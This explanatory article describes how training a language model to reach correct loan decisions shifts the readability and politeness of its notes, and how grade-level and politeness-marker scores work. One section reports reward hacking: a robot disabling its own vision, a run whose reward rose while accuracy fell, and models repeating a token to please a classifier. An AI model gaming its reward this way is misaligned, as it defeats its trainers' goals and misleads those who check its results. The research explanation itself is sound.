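# How training a language model for correct predictions changes the readability and politeness of its text

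## How a model is trained to be right, and what the reward leaves out

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn to write from a very large body of text. Developers often train them further by giving them problems with known answers and rewarding them when the final answer is right. The reward does not depend on the reasoning and explanation around the answer, but the training can still make that text harder to read or less polite. Researchers have seen such changes in models trained on mathematics and in one trained to decide mortgage applications.

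A borrower in Ohio with an income of $42,000 a year asks for $205,000 to refinance a house valued at $255,000, and the lender denies the loan. In *LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making*, Cheng, Wang and Ghose (2026) gave files like this one to a small open model, Qwen3-4B. For each file, the model wrote some private reasoning, then a short note, then a decision to approve or deny. The prompts alternated between asking for a note to the loan officer and a note to the applicant, and the applicant version told the model to be polite and encouraging and to avoid jargon. At first, the reward was 1 if the decision matched the lender's and 0 otherwise, regardless of how the note was written. After training, the model made far better decisions, but its notes to applicants were less polite and about two and a half school grades harder to read.

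### From examples to rewards

Mathematically, a language model is a probability distribution over texts. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given everything written so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The software draws one according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. As Lambert sets out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the probability of a whole text is the product of all these steps:

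P(text) = P(token 1) × P(token 2, given token 1) × P(token 3, given tokens 1 and 2) × …

Suppose that after "Your application has been" a model assigns a probability of 0.5 to "denied" and 0.1 to "declined". The first wording is then five times as likely as the second, although both convey the same decision. A model's style is how it distributes probability over texts that would serve the same purpose, and every kind of training changes that distribution.

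In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect prompts with good answers and adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its probabilities, so that each token of each example becomes more likely. Cheng and colleagues began this way, with 30,000 loan files. Notes written by people would have cost too much, so they had a stronger model, OpenAI's GPT-5, write the note and the decision for each file. When GPT-5 got the decision wrong, they had it reflect once and try again. Because this method trains the model to reproduce the wording of the examples, the model also learns courtesy if the examples are courteous.

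In reinforcement learning, a model learns from grades on its own answers rather than from example answers. A scoring rule grades each answer, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method that ChatGPT made famous, the grade comes from a second model trained on people's preferences between answers, which are influenced by tone. Lambert describes that stage of training as largely about style.

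A correctness reward replaces the reward model with a program that checks the answer. *Tulu 3* (2024), which named this approach reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, gives a fixed reward when the program verifies the answer and 0 when it does not. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) describes it as the de facto method in fields such as mathematics and code, where answers can be checked against a ground truth.

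Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, prove that supervised fine-tuning can move a model only a bounded distance from human language, because the model has to keep fitting the same examples. There is no such bound with a correctness reward, and the reasoning can turn into anything as long as the probability of the right answer does not fall. The proof shows what can happen but does not measure how far any real model drifts.

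### Eight answers to one loan

Cheng and colleagues used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical problems. In reinforcement learning, the "policy" is the model in its current state. GRPO grades each answer against other answers to the same prompt.

Suppose we sample eight answers about the Ohio loan. Eight is a realistic number because Cheng and colleagues tried groups of eight and sixteen, and sixteen roughly doubled the training time for little gain. Sampling is random, so the answers differ in wording and sometimes in verdict. In this example, five deny the loan, as the lender did, and three approve it. The notes below are invented for illustration.

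| Answer | How the note begins | Decision | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Thank you for applying. Your income is too low for this loan. | Deny | 1 | +0.375 |
| 2 | Verified income is insufficient to support the obligation. | Deny | 1 | +0.375 |
| 3 | We are sorry that we cannot lend you this amount. | Deny | 1 | +0.375 |
| 4 | Repayment capacity does not meet underwriting guidelines. | Deny | 1 | +0.375 |
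| 5 | The monthly payments would take too much of your pay. | Deny | 1 | +0.375 |
| 6 | Thank you for applying. Your house is worth more than the loan. | Approve | 0 | −0.625 |
| 7 | Good news! You have plenty of equity in your home. | Approve | 0 | −0.625 |
| 8 | The loan-to-value ratio is within acceptable limits. | Approve | 0 | −0.625 |

The rewards are five ones and three zeros, so the group's average is 5/8 = 0.625. An answer's advantage is its reward minus that average, which is 1 − 0.625 = 0.375 for each right answer and 0 − 0.625 = −0.625 for each wrong one. The eight advantages sum to zero. If all eight answers had been right, the average would have been 1 and every advantage 0, so the model would have learned nothing from this loan. If only one had been right, its advantage would have been 0.875, so a right answer is reinforced most strongly when it is the only one in its group.

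The original algorithm also divides by the group's standard deviation, here about 0.48, which would turn the two figures into roughly 0.77 and −1.29. Cheng and colleagues leave this step out. A good argument for doing so is that the division gives extra weight to prompts on which nearly all the answers agree, a bias that *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) identifies in GRPO.

To update the weights, the algorithm takes each answer's probability under the new weights and divides it by the probability under the weights that produced the answer. It multiplies this ratio by the answer's advantage and adds up the results. Maximizing the total raises the probability of answers 1 to 5 and lowers that of answers 6 to 8. A clipping rule stops the gains once the ratio leaves a narrow band around 1, to keep a single batch from changing the model too much.

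The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of all its tokens. In the mortgage experiment, those tokens include the reasoning, the note and the decision, so the one word that earned the reward is not treated separately. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) states that correctness rewards generally give every token in a response the same reward. "Thank you" in answer 1 therefore has an advantage of 0.375, the same as "Deny", and so does "insufficient to support the obligation" in answer 2. In answer 6, "Thank you" has an advantage of −0.625 because the verdict that followed it was wrong.

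The model's decision comes after its note and depends on it, so rewarding a correct decision also reinforces a note that named the relevant facts. Cheng and colleagues intend this effect and expect it to produce better-grounded explanations. But the reward also reinforces parts of the note that did not help the decision. Over thousands of loans, these unintended effects may cancel out or accumulate in one direction.

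Trainers have ways of holding a model in place while this goes on. The usual one is a KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution P lies from another, Q:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · log( P(x) / Q(x) )

The sum runs over all possible texts x. It is zero when the two distributions are identical, and it grows when the new model P assigns probability to texts that were unlikely under the reference model Q. GRPO subtracts a multiple of this quantity from its objective. Lambert's intuition for the penalty is that the starting model has "a style that you would like to stay close to". The penalty is the only part of the objective in which wording matters for its own sake, but it discourages every departure from the starting model, including those that make the decisions right.

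*DeepSeekMath* keeps the reference model fixed through a whole round of training. Cheng and colleagues instead compare the model with the previous version of itself, which wrote the current batch of answers. This limits how much the model changes at each step but doesn't keep it close to where it started.

Another safeguard is the adapter, a small set of added weights that developers can train, freeze or switch off while the main model stays fixed. In the correctness stage, Cheng and colleagues froze the main model and trained only an adapter; a second adapter, for tone, came later. Because the main weights are frozen, switching off the adapter restores the original model. The style of the text can still change while the adapter is on, because the added weights influence the probability of every token.

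### What counts as style drift

Style drift is a change in how a model writes that its trainers did not build into the training signal. To detect it, researchers give the model the same prompts at two points in training and compare the writing on some measure, such as a readability grade. The change can be good or bad, so notes that became easier to read would also count as drift. What the prompt asks for does not affect whether a change counts. In the mortgage experiment, the applicant's prompt always asked for politeness, but no reward depended on politeness during the correctness stage.

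Researchers also use an older, related term, language drift. *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (2019) reported it in agents fine-tuned on an external reward without constraints. *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020) described how agents trained only to complete a task "slowly lose syntactic and semantic properties of language". Sullivan and Koller define language drift formally as the expected KL divergence between human language and the model's output. Style drift can be much milder, because a model's style can change while its output remains good English, as in a refusal written for a ninth-grader.

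Reward hacking is a different failure, in which the model maximises its reward, a proxy for the result its trainers want, "while actively degrading or bypassing the intended objective" (*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a 2026 survey). *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the classic example of a cleaning robot that is rewarded for an office free of messes and disables its own vision so that it will not find any. In practice the warning sign is a reward that rises while the real result gets worse. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's account of failed training runs, mentions one in which the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

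Reward hacking can also damage language. Sullivan and Koller cite models that learned to repeat a single token because the sentiment classifier that supplied their reward scored the repetition highly. That reward depended on the wording, and the repetition exploited a flaw in it. The mortgage model, by contrast, received its reward for making correct decisions.

The model's drift is closer to what Amodei and colleagues call a negative side effect. In their example, a robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room knocks over a vase in its path, because an objective about one thing "implicitly expresses indifference" to the rest. The comparison is slightly imperfect, since the robot saves time by knocking over the vase, whereas a model may gain nothing by dropping a "thank you".

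To show a trade-off between style and accuracy, researchers have to reverse the change in style that came with training and see whether accuracy falls. The change alone is not evidence of a trade-off. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning. According to Sullivan and Koller, when its developers added a penalty to keep it to one language, the text became more readable but performance dropped.

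Sullivan and Koller prove that for any limit on language drift, some looser limit allows a higher expected reward. This does not by itself show that the reasoning becomes harder to read, because their measure of drift covers the answer as well as the reasoning. A model that merely becomes surer of "Deny" has drifted by their definition, even if the note before it stays the same word for word. They concede this, but reply that when a wrong line of reasoning starts to end in right answers, its words have in effect changed their meaning. That is a fair point about problems too hard for the people who would check them, but it applies much less to a mortgage note whose reasons were plain and sound to begin with.

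Simple neglect means that nobody ever worked on the quality. Lambert gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model that has only had its initial training on raw text. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it supplies George W. Bush and then rambles about executive orders, gambling law and the calendar for 2009. The writing is poor, but it hasn't become worse. Qwen3-4B, by contrast, wrote to applicants at about a seventh-grade level before the loan training, so its readability could decline.

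### Who has to read the text

How much a drift matters depends on the reader. In the workflow that Cheng and colleagues describe, a loan officer reviews the model's recommendation, and the applicant later receives the decision with its reasons. The officer wants precise, risk-focused language, so a dense sentence about repayment capacity may suit them, but the applicant may not know the term. US consumer-finance rules require lenders to give specific reasons for a denial, and a reason the applicant can't follow does little to help them correct a mistake in their file or do better next time. Cheng and colleagues set a maximum reading level of grade eight for applicants because borrowers vary so much in literacy.

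A checker, such as an auditor, a safety researcher, or a second model standing in for one, reads the reasoning to find errors or signs of bad intent. Checkers need the reasoning to be legible, meaning that they can easily and reliably tell whether it is right. Sullivan and Koller print a passage in which a small Llama model, trained with a correctness reward on school arithmetic, confuses the cost of grooming a dog with the cost of the dog itself, which the problem never states. Sentence length and syllable counts do not detect this kind of fault, and a checker has to work out whether the model misread the problem or only misnamed a quantity.

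Readable reasoning matters more when a model acts on its own, because people then have few other places to look for its intentions. Having a similar model check the reasoning may not solve the problem. Sullivan and Koller found that separate training runs, started from the same model on the same data, developed different linguistic habits, and they warn that a model from one run may be unable to follow the reasoning of a model from another.

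## What readability means and how it is scored

Cheng and colleagues' finding that notes to applicants became about two and a half grades harder to read rests on the Flesch-Kincaid Grade Level. Anyone can work out this score by counting sentences, words and syllables:

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

The result is a US school grade, so a score of 8 means a text for eighth graders, who are 13 or 14 years old. The calculation uses nothing else about the text, so shuffling the words within every sentence would not change the grade.

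### Where the numbers come from

Flesch (1948), in *A new readability yardstick*, had already combined the same two averages into a "reading ease" score, where a higher number means an easier text. Other formulas relied on lists of familiar words. In *How to Write Plain English*, Flesch recalls trying these lists on texts for adults without success, so he used word length instead. Word length works to a degree because common words tend to be short.

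Kincaid, Fishburne and colleagues (1975), in *Derivation of New Readability Formulas*, refitted Flesch's formula for the US Navy, whose manuals were too hard for many of the sailors who used them. They gave 531 trainees a standard reading test to find each one's reading grade level. Each trainee then tried to fill the gaps in nine of eighteen passages from Navy manuals, with every fifth word missing. A passage counted as ninth-grade material if half of the trainees who read at ninth-grade level could restore at least 35% of the missing words. Kincaid and colleagues then used regression to find the multipliers that best predicted the passages' grades from sentence length and a measure of word difficulty.

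A grade of 8 means that only about half of eighth-grade readers are expected to reach a pass mark, which Kincaid and colleagues equate with roughly 75% on a multiple-choice test. The formula's constants come from just eighteen passages of Navy prose, averaging 170 words each, so the score for a short note to a loan applicant is a rough estimate.

Ehara (2026), in *Interpreting Classical Readability Formulae as Surprisal*, calculates that if sentence length stays fixed, a text that is one grade harder uses words that are about 15% rarer in English. Separate measurements of children's vocabulary give almost the same figure for one year of growth. Ehara concludes that the grade is a vocabulary scale, but this is true only of the syllable term. A text can also gain a grade by adding 2.6 words to its average sentence, without using rarer words.

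### Two refusals scored by hand

Here are two invented ways of refusing the same loan:

- Plain: "We cannot lend you this money because your pay is too low."
- Formal: "We denied your application because verified income is insufficient to support repayment."

Both sentences have 12 words, so the first term is 0.39 × 12 = 4.68 for each. The plain refusal has 15 syllables, or 1.25 per word, and the formal one has 26, or 2.17 per word.

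- Plain: 4.68 + 11.8 × 1.25 − 15.59 = 3.8
- Formal: 4.68 + 11.8 × 2.17 − 15.59 = 14.7

Eleven extra syllables raise the sentence's score from fourth grade to college level. In a 12-word sentence, each syllable adds 11.8/12, or nearly one grade, so one word can change the score a lot. Replacing "insufficient" with "too low" lowers the formal refusal's score to 11.3.

The shift of two and a half grades in the mortgage notes is much smaller. A text's grade rises that much if its sentences grow by about six words, or if roughly one word in five gains a syllable. We can't tell from the grade alone which of these happened, and sentence length and word length can move in opposite directions.

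Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, tested whether language models that rewrite a text change only what the user asked them to change. One model, which they had trained to hit targets for reading difficulty and formality, was asked to make a news story about a singer much more informal and leave everything else alone. In the rewrite, the singer was "totally getting roasted" on Twitter. The average word lost 0.1 syllables, which lowered the grade by 1.2. But filler phrases lengthened the average sentence from 23 words to 33, which raised the grade by 3.9. Overall, the grade rose from 9.9 to 12.6, so by the formula the chatty version was almost three years harder.

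Chang and colleagues also asked for a Reddit post to be more formal and easier to read. The original had a grade of 6.0 and the trained model's version 5.8, although "i know x from high school" had become "I am acquainted with x from high school". The trained model used longer words but cut the average sentence from 22.5 words to 12.5, which lowered the grade by more than the longer words raised it. Before its training, the same model had used longer words without shortening the sentences, and its version scored 13.2. Chang and colleagues picked these single texts to illustrate the effect, so the examples don't show how common it is.

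Human writing can also get an easier score through shorter sentences alone. *Science Out of Its Ivory Tower* (Wang, Sterman and colleagues, 2024) compares 3,430 scientific abstracts with statements that the same researchers wrote for readers outside the field. The statements have an average grade of 18.6, against 19.2 for the abstracts. Their words are no more common, but their sentences are 1.5 words shorter. The grade formula multiplies sentence length by 0.39, so the shorter sentences account for the whole difference. When Wang and colleagues used a similar formula as a training reward, the model's texts also seemed easier but kept many of their technical terms.

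### Ease, comprehension and legibility

A readability grade measures surface ease, based on how short the words and sentences are. Comprehension is what a reader understands from the text, which researchers usually test with questions. Legibility is how easily a checker can catch mistakes in the text. For example, an applicant who comprehends a loan refusal can explain why the lender said no, and if the refusal is also legible, the applicant would notice if the lender had used the wrong income.

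These qualities often go together, but it is easy to write texts in which they don't:

| Invented text | Grade | Would a reader understand it? | Could a reader catch a mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Your debt is low. That is why we said no. Your home went up in price. So it is worth less. | −1.7 | No, because the reasons make no sense | Yes, at once |
| We said no because your back end is too high. | 1.3 | Only someone who works in lending | Only someone with the file who knows the limit |
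| Pay thin. Debt past cap. House fine. Case two holds. So no. | −2.9 | Only the gist | No, because the cap and "case two" are never explained |
| If you send us proof within thirty days that your pay has gone up, or that you have paid off one of the loans we listed, we will look at your file again, and we will not charge you a fee for doing so. | 14.7 | Yes, with a little patience | Yes, because each condition is stated |

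Very short sentences can score below zero, and the text "No." gets the lowest possible grade, −3.4. "Back end" consists of two easy words, but an applicant would not know that lenders use it to mean the share of a borrower's monthly income that goes to debt payments. Most adults would find the long sentence easier than the formal refusal above because nearly all of its words have one syllable, but the two get the same grade.

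Making a text easier to read can make it less legible, meaning harder to check for mistakes. The plain refusal scores at grade 3.8 but gives the applicant no figure to check. A version that stated the income the lender used would be longer and might score worse, but it would let the applicant spot a mistake. Researchers have to measure legibility by giving people reasoning that contains mistakes and counting how many they find.

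In *The Role of Word Difficulty and Sentence Length in Text Comprehension*, Duffy and U'Ren (1982) found that a text's readability grade can change a great deal without readers understanding it any better. They rewrote eight passages from a standard reading test. Simpler words alone lowered the average grade from 11.3 to 9.6, simpler sentences alone lowered it to 7.7, and both together lowered it to 5.5. Navy recruits then read the passages in five experiments, which varied the time allowed, the type of test, and whether the readers knew the questions in advance. The researchers chose unfamiliar topics and readers with little motivation because earlier work suggested that easier writing would help most under those conditions.

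The rewriting had no practical effect on comprehension, except that weak readers who saw the questions only after the passage was taken away did better when the vocabulary was simpler. Simplifying the vocabulary had lowered the readability grade less than the other revisions.

Duffy and U'Ren suggest why a formula can predict comprehension well and still be a poor guide to improving it. A conscientious writer uses simple words and sentences, but also organizes the text well and gives examples, so among texts written without the formula in mind, low grade levels go with good explanations. Changing only the words and sentences leaves the rest of the explanation as good or bad as before. Similarly, when the grade level of a model's text shifts during training, its readers may understand just as much or as little as they did. The exception is still a reason for concern about loan notes, because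 an applicant who reads poorly and goes through a letter once is in much the same position as the weak readers in that experiment.

### How well the scores match readers' judgements

Researchers who test a formula usually ask people to rate texts and then calculate the correlation between the ratings and the formula's scores. A correlation of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cachola, Khashabi and Dredze, 2025) compared eight readability formulas with people's ratings of 60 summaries of scientific papers. The Flesch-Kincaid grade, the most popular measure in the plain-language summary research they surveyed, had a correlation of only 0.16 with the ratings. The best formulas, which use letters per word or a list of familiar words, reached 0.36 and 0.37. People gave one summary an average of 4.05 out of 5 for reading ease, but most of the formulas put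 it at college level or above. It used the term "acute respiratory distress syndrome" and explained in the same sentence that this is a very serious lung disease. The explanation helps the reader, but the formulas only penalize the long words.

Sixty summaries from one field is a small sample. *Readability Reconsidered* (Belem, Glenn and colleagues, 2025) compared readability scores with ratings or intended school levels in five English datasets. The correlation for the grade was 0.15 on summaries of scientific papers, close to Cachola and colleagues' figure. It was between 0.36 and 0.40 on three other datasets and 0.58 on a small set of answers to "why" questions at three levels of schooling. These are rank correlations, which tend to be lower than the usual kind. The formula is therefore of some use, but how well it works depends heavily on the texts. Counting the difficult words in a text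 did better on average than any of the formulas.

Belem and colleagues also looked at the reasons people gave for 90 judgements of this kind. The most common reason was wording, especially technical terms. People also mentioned whether a topic belonged to a particular stage of school, and often called a text elementary because it used examples or analogies. A formula based on sentence length and syllable counts doesn't measure most of these features.

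In both studies, language models asked to rate the texts agreed with people better than the formulas did. The models' correlations with people's ratings were between 0.45 and 0.56 in Cachola and colleagues' study and as high as 0.73 in Belem and colleagues'.

People are also an imperfect standard. Hsu, Feldhus and Hakimov (2024), in *Free-text Rationale Generation under Readability Level Control*, prompted language models to explain their decisions for a sixth grader, a middle-school student, a high-school student or a college student. Five annotators then read 200 explanations of decisions about hate speech and guessed the level. Their guesses matched the prompted level 23.7% of the time, while random guessing would give 25%. Agreement among their ratings was also close to chance. This may be partly because the models didn't write four clearly different kinds of text, since the measured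 scores of neighbouring levels overlapped. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume readers would notice a shift of a grade or two.

Ratings also come after the reading is over. Flesch wrote in 1948 that data on how easily adults read a passage would be far better than children's test answers, but that nobody had such data. *Eye Tracking Based Cognitive Evaluation of Automatic Readability Assessment Methods* (Gruteke Klein, Frenkel and colleagues, 2025) now provides it. The study tracked the eyes of 638 adults, 278 of them non-native speakers, as they read paragraphs from news articles, either in the original form or as simplified by language teachers. Native speakers read the simplified versions about 12 milliseconds per word faster, and non-native speakers about 32 milliseconds per word faster.

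Gruteke Klein and colleagues then tested whether a drop in a text's score predicted a drop in the time people needed to read it. They compared two versions of the same paragraph, so the topic stayed the same. The Flesch-Kincaid grade and the other formulas did poorly, as did two commercial systems that schools use. Language models such as GPT-5 also did poorly, even though language models had done well at matching ratings. Most of the formulas did better when the researchers compared paragraphs on different topics, which suggests that formulas partly measure a text's subject rather than how it is written.

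A higher grade for the mortgage notes is therefore good evidence that their words or sentences got longer, but weak evidence that applicants found them harder to read. Finding that out would require testing the notes with applicants.

### What the grade misses

Psycholinguists, who study how people process language, have other ways to measure difficulty. The most successful one in the eye-tracking study was surprisal, which measures how unexpected a word is after the words before it:

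surprisal = −log₂ P(word, given the words before it)

A word's surprisal is calculated from the probability a language model assigns to it. A probability of 1/2 gives a surprisal of 1 bit, and 1/32 gives 5 bits. People take longer to read words with high surprisal. The news articles averaged 5.01 bits per word before simplification and 4.77 after. Surprisal also rises for rare sequences of common words, such as "Case two holds" in a letter about a loan, which is very easy according to its grade.

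Surprisal scores depend on the language model used to compute them. Gruteke Klein and colleagues tried 32 models and found that those worse at predicting text often matched human reading better. The difference was much smaller when they compared two versions of the same text.

Other measures concern the structure of a sentence. Dependency length is the distance between words that belong together grammatically, such as a subject and its verb. A reduced relative clause leaves out words like "who was", so the reader may misread the sentence at first. A noun stack is a row of nouns whose relations the reader has to work out. In these invented pairs, the version that is harder to follow never gets the higher grade:

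| Feature | Harder version | Grade | Easier version | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long dependency | The income the form you sent us in March lists is too low. | 2.2 | The form you sent us in March lists an income that is too low. | 2.5 |
| Reduced relative clause | The applicant sent the form called us. | 2.3 | The applicant who was sent the form called us. | 2.3 |
| Noun stack | Your home loan rate lock fee is due. | −0.7 | You owe the fee for holding the rate on your home loan. | 1.9 |

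In the long dependency, eight words separate "income" from its verb, "is". In the reduced relative clause, "sent" looks like the main verb until the reader reaches "called" and has to start again. Surprisal should also be high at "called", because few sentences continue that way. Adding "for" and "on" makes the noun stack easier to read, but it also lengthens the sentence, which raises its grade by two and a half.

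These structural measures have a weaker record than surprisal. Gruteke Klein and colleagues tested one based on dependency length and another based on how many grammatical links a reader has to keep open at once, and in most cases neither predicted how much time simplification saved readers. But their texts were edited news articles, which probably contain few sentences as tangled as those in the table. The measures could still be useful for a model whose writing has drifted far from edited prose.

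## What politeness means and how it is scored

Politeness density, the other measure that changed in the mortgage study, is the share of a note's tokens that belong to listed politeness markers such as "thank you" and "please". The list comes from research on how people phrase requests, which builds on a theory of why people are polite.

### Face

Brown and Levinson (1987), in *Politeness*, found close parallels in how speakers of English, Tamil and Tzeltal, a Mayan language of Mexico, phrase things politely. They explain these parallels by "face", roughly in the sense of saving or losing face. Positive face is the wish to be liked and approved of, and negative face is the wish to act freely, without others imposing.

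Disapproving of someone or refusing to cooperate with them threatens their positive face, while requests and advice threaten their negative face, according to eLanguages' *social interaction and face*, a university teaching page on the theory. A loan refusal that ends with tips for next time therefore threatens both.

Speakers can soften the threat in several ways. Suppose a lender needs a missing pay slip:

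- Blunt: "Send the pay slip."
- Positive politeness, which shows approval or friendship: "You've done a great job on this form. Let's get that last pay slip in."
- Negative politeness, which plays down the imposition: "I'm sorry to trouble you, but could you possibly send the pay slip?"
- A hint: "The file seems to be one pay slip short."

The hint imposes least, but the applicant may not realize that the lender wants anything.

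### The Stanford politeness corpus

In *A computational approach to politeness with application to social factors* (2013), Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Sudhof and colleagues tested the theory on real requests. They gathered about 409,000 from Wikipedia, where volunteer editors write to each other, and from Stack Exchange, a family of question-and-answer sites. People rated 10,957 of them for politeness. Each rated request was exactly two sentences long, to keep length from affecting the ratings, and ended in a question.

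Five raters, all living in the United States, scored each request by imagining that a co-worker had emailed it to them and moving a slider between "very impolite" and "very polite". Some people score more generously than others, so the researchers put every rater's scores on a common scale before averaging them. An average request scores 0, and the standard deviation is 0.7.

The raters agreed far more often about the most and least polite requests than about those in between. All five raters chose the same side of the scale for 62% of the Wikipedia requests in the least polite quarter and 51% in the most polite quarter, but for only 8% and 3% in the two middle quarters.

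The researchers then used software to find twenty strategies in the Wikipedia requests, by matching word lists and grammatical patterns. These are some of them, with the average rating of the requests that used each one:

| Strategy | Example from the corpus | Average rating | Share in the politest quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gratitude | "I really appreciate that you've done them." | 0.87 | 78% |
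| Deference | "Nice work so far on your rewrite." | 0.78 | 70% |
| Indirect opening | "By the way, where did you find…" | 0.63 | 58% |
| "Please" inside the sentence | "Could you please say more…" | 0.49 | 57% |
| "Could you" or "would you" | "Could/Would you…" | 0.47 | 52% |
| Apology | "Sorry to bother you…" | 0.36 | 53% |
| Hedge | "I suggest we start with…" | 0.14 | 28% |
| "Please" as the first word | "Please do not remove warnings…" | −0.30 | 22% |
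| "You" as the first word | "You've reverted yourself…" | −0.30 | 17% |
| Appeal to fact | "In fact you did link…" | −0.38 | 13% |
| Direct opening | "So can you retrieve it or not?" | −0.43 | 9% |

"Please" makes a request more polite in the middle of a sentence and less polite at the start, where it usually introduces a command. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues suggest that the command can make the "please" seem insincere.

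To test how well these strategies predict politeness ratings, the researchers trained a classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories, to tell the politest quarter of requests from the least polite quarter. Guessing would be right half the time. On Wikipedia, a classifier that used only individual words was right 79.8% of the time, and adding the strategies raised this to 83.8%. New human raters matched the original ratings 86.7% of the time. On Stack Exchange, the full classifier was right 78.2% of the time and human raters 80.9%.

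These figures slightly overstate the method's accuracy, because the test left out the middle half of the requests, where people disagree most. After training on Wikipedia, the classifier was also much less accurate on Stack Exchange, where it classified only 67.5% of requests correctly. A lender's letter differs from a Wikipedia request more than a Stack Exchange comment does. It also refuses a request instead of making one, so a hedge that makes a request gentler might make a refusal sound evasive.

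### Politeness density

Cheng and colleagues turned the Stanford strategies into a single number for each note to an applicant:

politeness density = tokens in politeness markers ÷ all tokens in the note

Here is an invented loan refusal: "Thank you for applying. We cannot lend you this money because your pay is too low. Please call us with any questions." If each word is one token, the note has 22 tokens. The three tokens in "Thank you" and "Please" are politeness markers, so the marker density is 3/22, or 0.14. Counting the three full stops as tokens too would lower it to 3/25, or 0.12.

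Cheng and colleagues give "thank you", "appreciate" and "please" as examples of markers, but their full list is almost certainly longer. Before training, the model's notes to applicants had an average density of 0.223. If those three were the only markers, a 100-word note would have to contain "thank you" about eleven times to score that high.

The extra markers may be ordinary words. *Politeness Strategies*, from the documentation for the text-analysis package Conversational Featurizer, describes the 21 features the package extracts, which are based on the Stanford work. They include first-person words, second-person words and words with a positive meaning. Some features, such as direct questions, were associated with lower politeness ratings in the corpus. Also counting "we", "us", "you" and "your" would raise the density of the invented refusal from 0.14 to 7/22, or 0.32.

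Explaining a decision tends to lower the density. Suppose the lender adds, "Your monthly debts take up 52% of your income, and our limit is 43%." The message still has only three markers, so the density falls from 0.14 to 0.08, although the applicant now knows the reason for the decision.

### Where the count goes wrong

The invented notes below show how much a density can differ from a reader's impression of politeness. The narrow density counts only "thank you", "appreciate" and "please", and the wide density adds all first- and second-person words. In the tone stage of the mortgage experiment, any density of 0.25 or more earned the full politeness reward.

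| Invented note | Narrow density | Wide density | Likely impression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thank you for applying. Thank you for your time. Thank you for your trust. Thank you for your patience. We must say no. Thank you. | 0.40 | 0.56 | Evasive, because it gives no reason |
| We read every page you sent. The payments would take 52% of your income, and our limit is 43%. A smaller loan would bring that down. I will hold your file open until June, and my direct line is below. | 0 | 0.18 | Respectful |
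| Thank you so much for sending a form with half the boxes empty. We do so appreciate a puzzle. Denied. | 0.15 | 0.20 | Sarcastic |
| You spent too much. You owe too much. We will not lend you a cent. | 0 | 0.27 | Rude |

Under the narrow count, the sarcastic note scores higher than the respectful one. The wide count is no better, because the rude note scores higher than the respectful one and high enough to earn the full reward. The five thank-yous score highest under both counts.

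Word order matters too. "Could you please send the form?" has a narrow density of 1/6, and "Please send the form" has 1/4, so the blunter request scores higher. For this reason, Niu and Bansal (2018), in *Polite Dialogue Generation Without Parallel Data*, trained a neural network on the Stanford ratings instead of spotting keywords, and used its score as a reward for a chatbot. People found the chatbot's replies more polite than the original version's and just as relevant. Such a score can account for word order, but it still depends on what American raters thought of requests on two websites.

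Sincerity is harder to capture. In Brown and Levinson's account, thanking someone threatens the speaker's own negative face because it acknowledges a debt. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues treat gratitude and deference as a social burden that the speaker takes on to balance the burden of the request. Thanks are convincing partly because of this burden, but for a model trained to raise its density of politeness markers, an extra "thank you" only adds two marker tokens.

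The right amount of politeness also depends on who is writing to whom. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues applied their classifier to Wikipedia elections and found that editors who won administrator status had been more polite before the election than those who lost. Afterward, the winners became less polite and the losers became more polite. This fits the theory, in which people with more power have less need to be polite. A lender has power over an applicant, so a curt letter from the lender may hurt more than the same words from a co-worker, even though both would have the same density.

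Other languages mark politeness differently. A German lender shows respect by writing "Sie" rather than "du" for "you", and a list of English thank-yous would miss this. Critics also argue that the idea of face itself is specific to particular cultures. O'Driscoll (1996), in *About face*, defends positive and negative face as universal, but only after revising Brown and Levinson's account of where they come from. Even if he is right, cultures that share a concern for face need not use the same markers.

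### What readers make of model-written politeness

*Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* (Zhao and Hawkins, 2025) gives some idea of how readers respond to polite text from language models. People and three language models wrote replies to someone asking for an opinion on, say, a presentation they had just given. Each scene specified what the person replying really thought, from zero to three hearts, and in most cases whether they wanted to be informative, kind or both. Another 156 people then chose between human and model replies, and preferred the model's in 66% of trials.

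Zhao and Hawkins then used two further models to label the politeness strategies in the replies, and corrected the labels by hand. The mix of strategies did not differ significantly between the preferred and rejected replies. A program that compared the overall meaning of the replies distinguished human from model writing 83% of the time, but identified the preferred reply only 54% of the time, barely better than chance. People were choosing the reply they liked better, which is not the same as rating its politeness. Still, the two groups should have differed more if markers were most of what makes a reply pleasant to read. In the mortgage study, too, readers rated the final model's notes as more polite than the untrained model's, although the average density of markers was the same.

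A language model can judge politeness from the whole text instead of counting words. *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used this method on remarks from Werewolf, a game in which language models tried to work out which players were secretly enemies. The judge sorted the remarks into blunt statements, positive politeness, negative politeness and hints. Its label was the same as the researchers' on 91% of the 43 remarks that two of them had independently labelled the same way.

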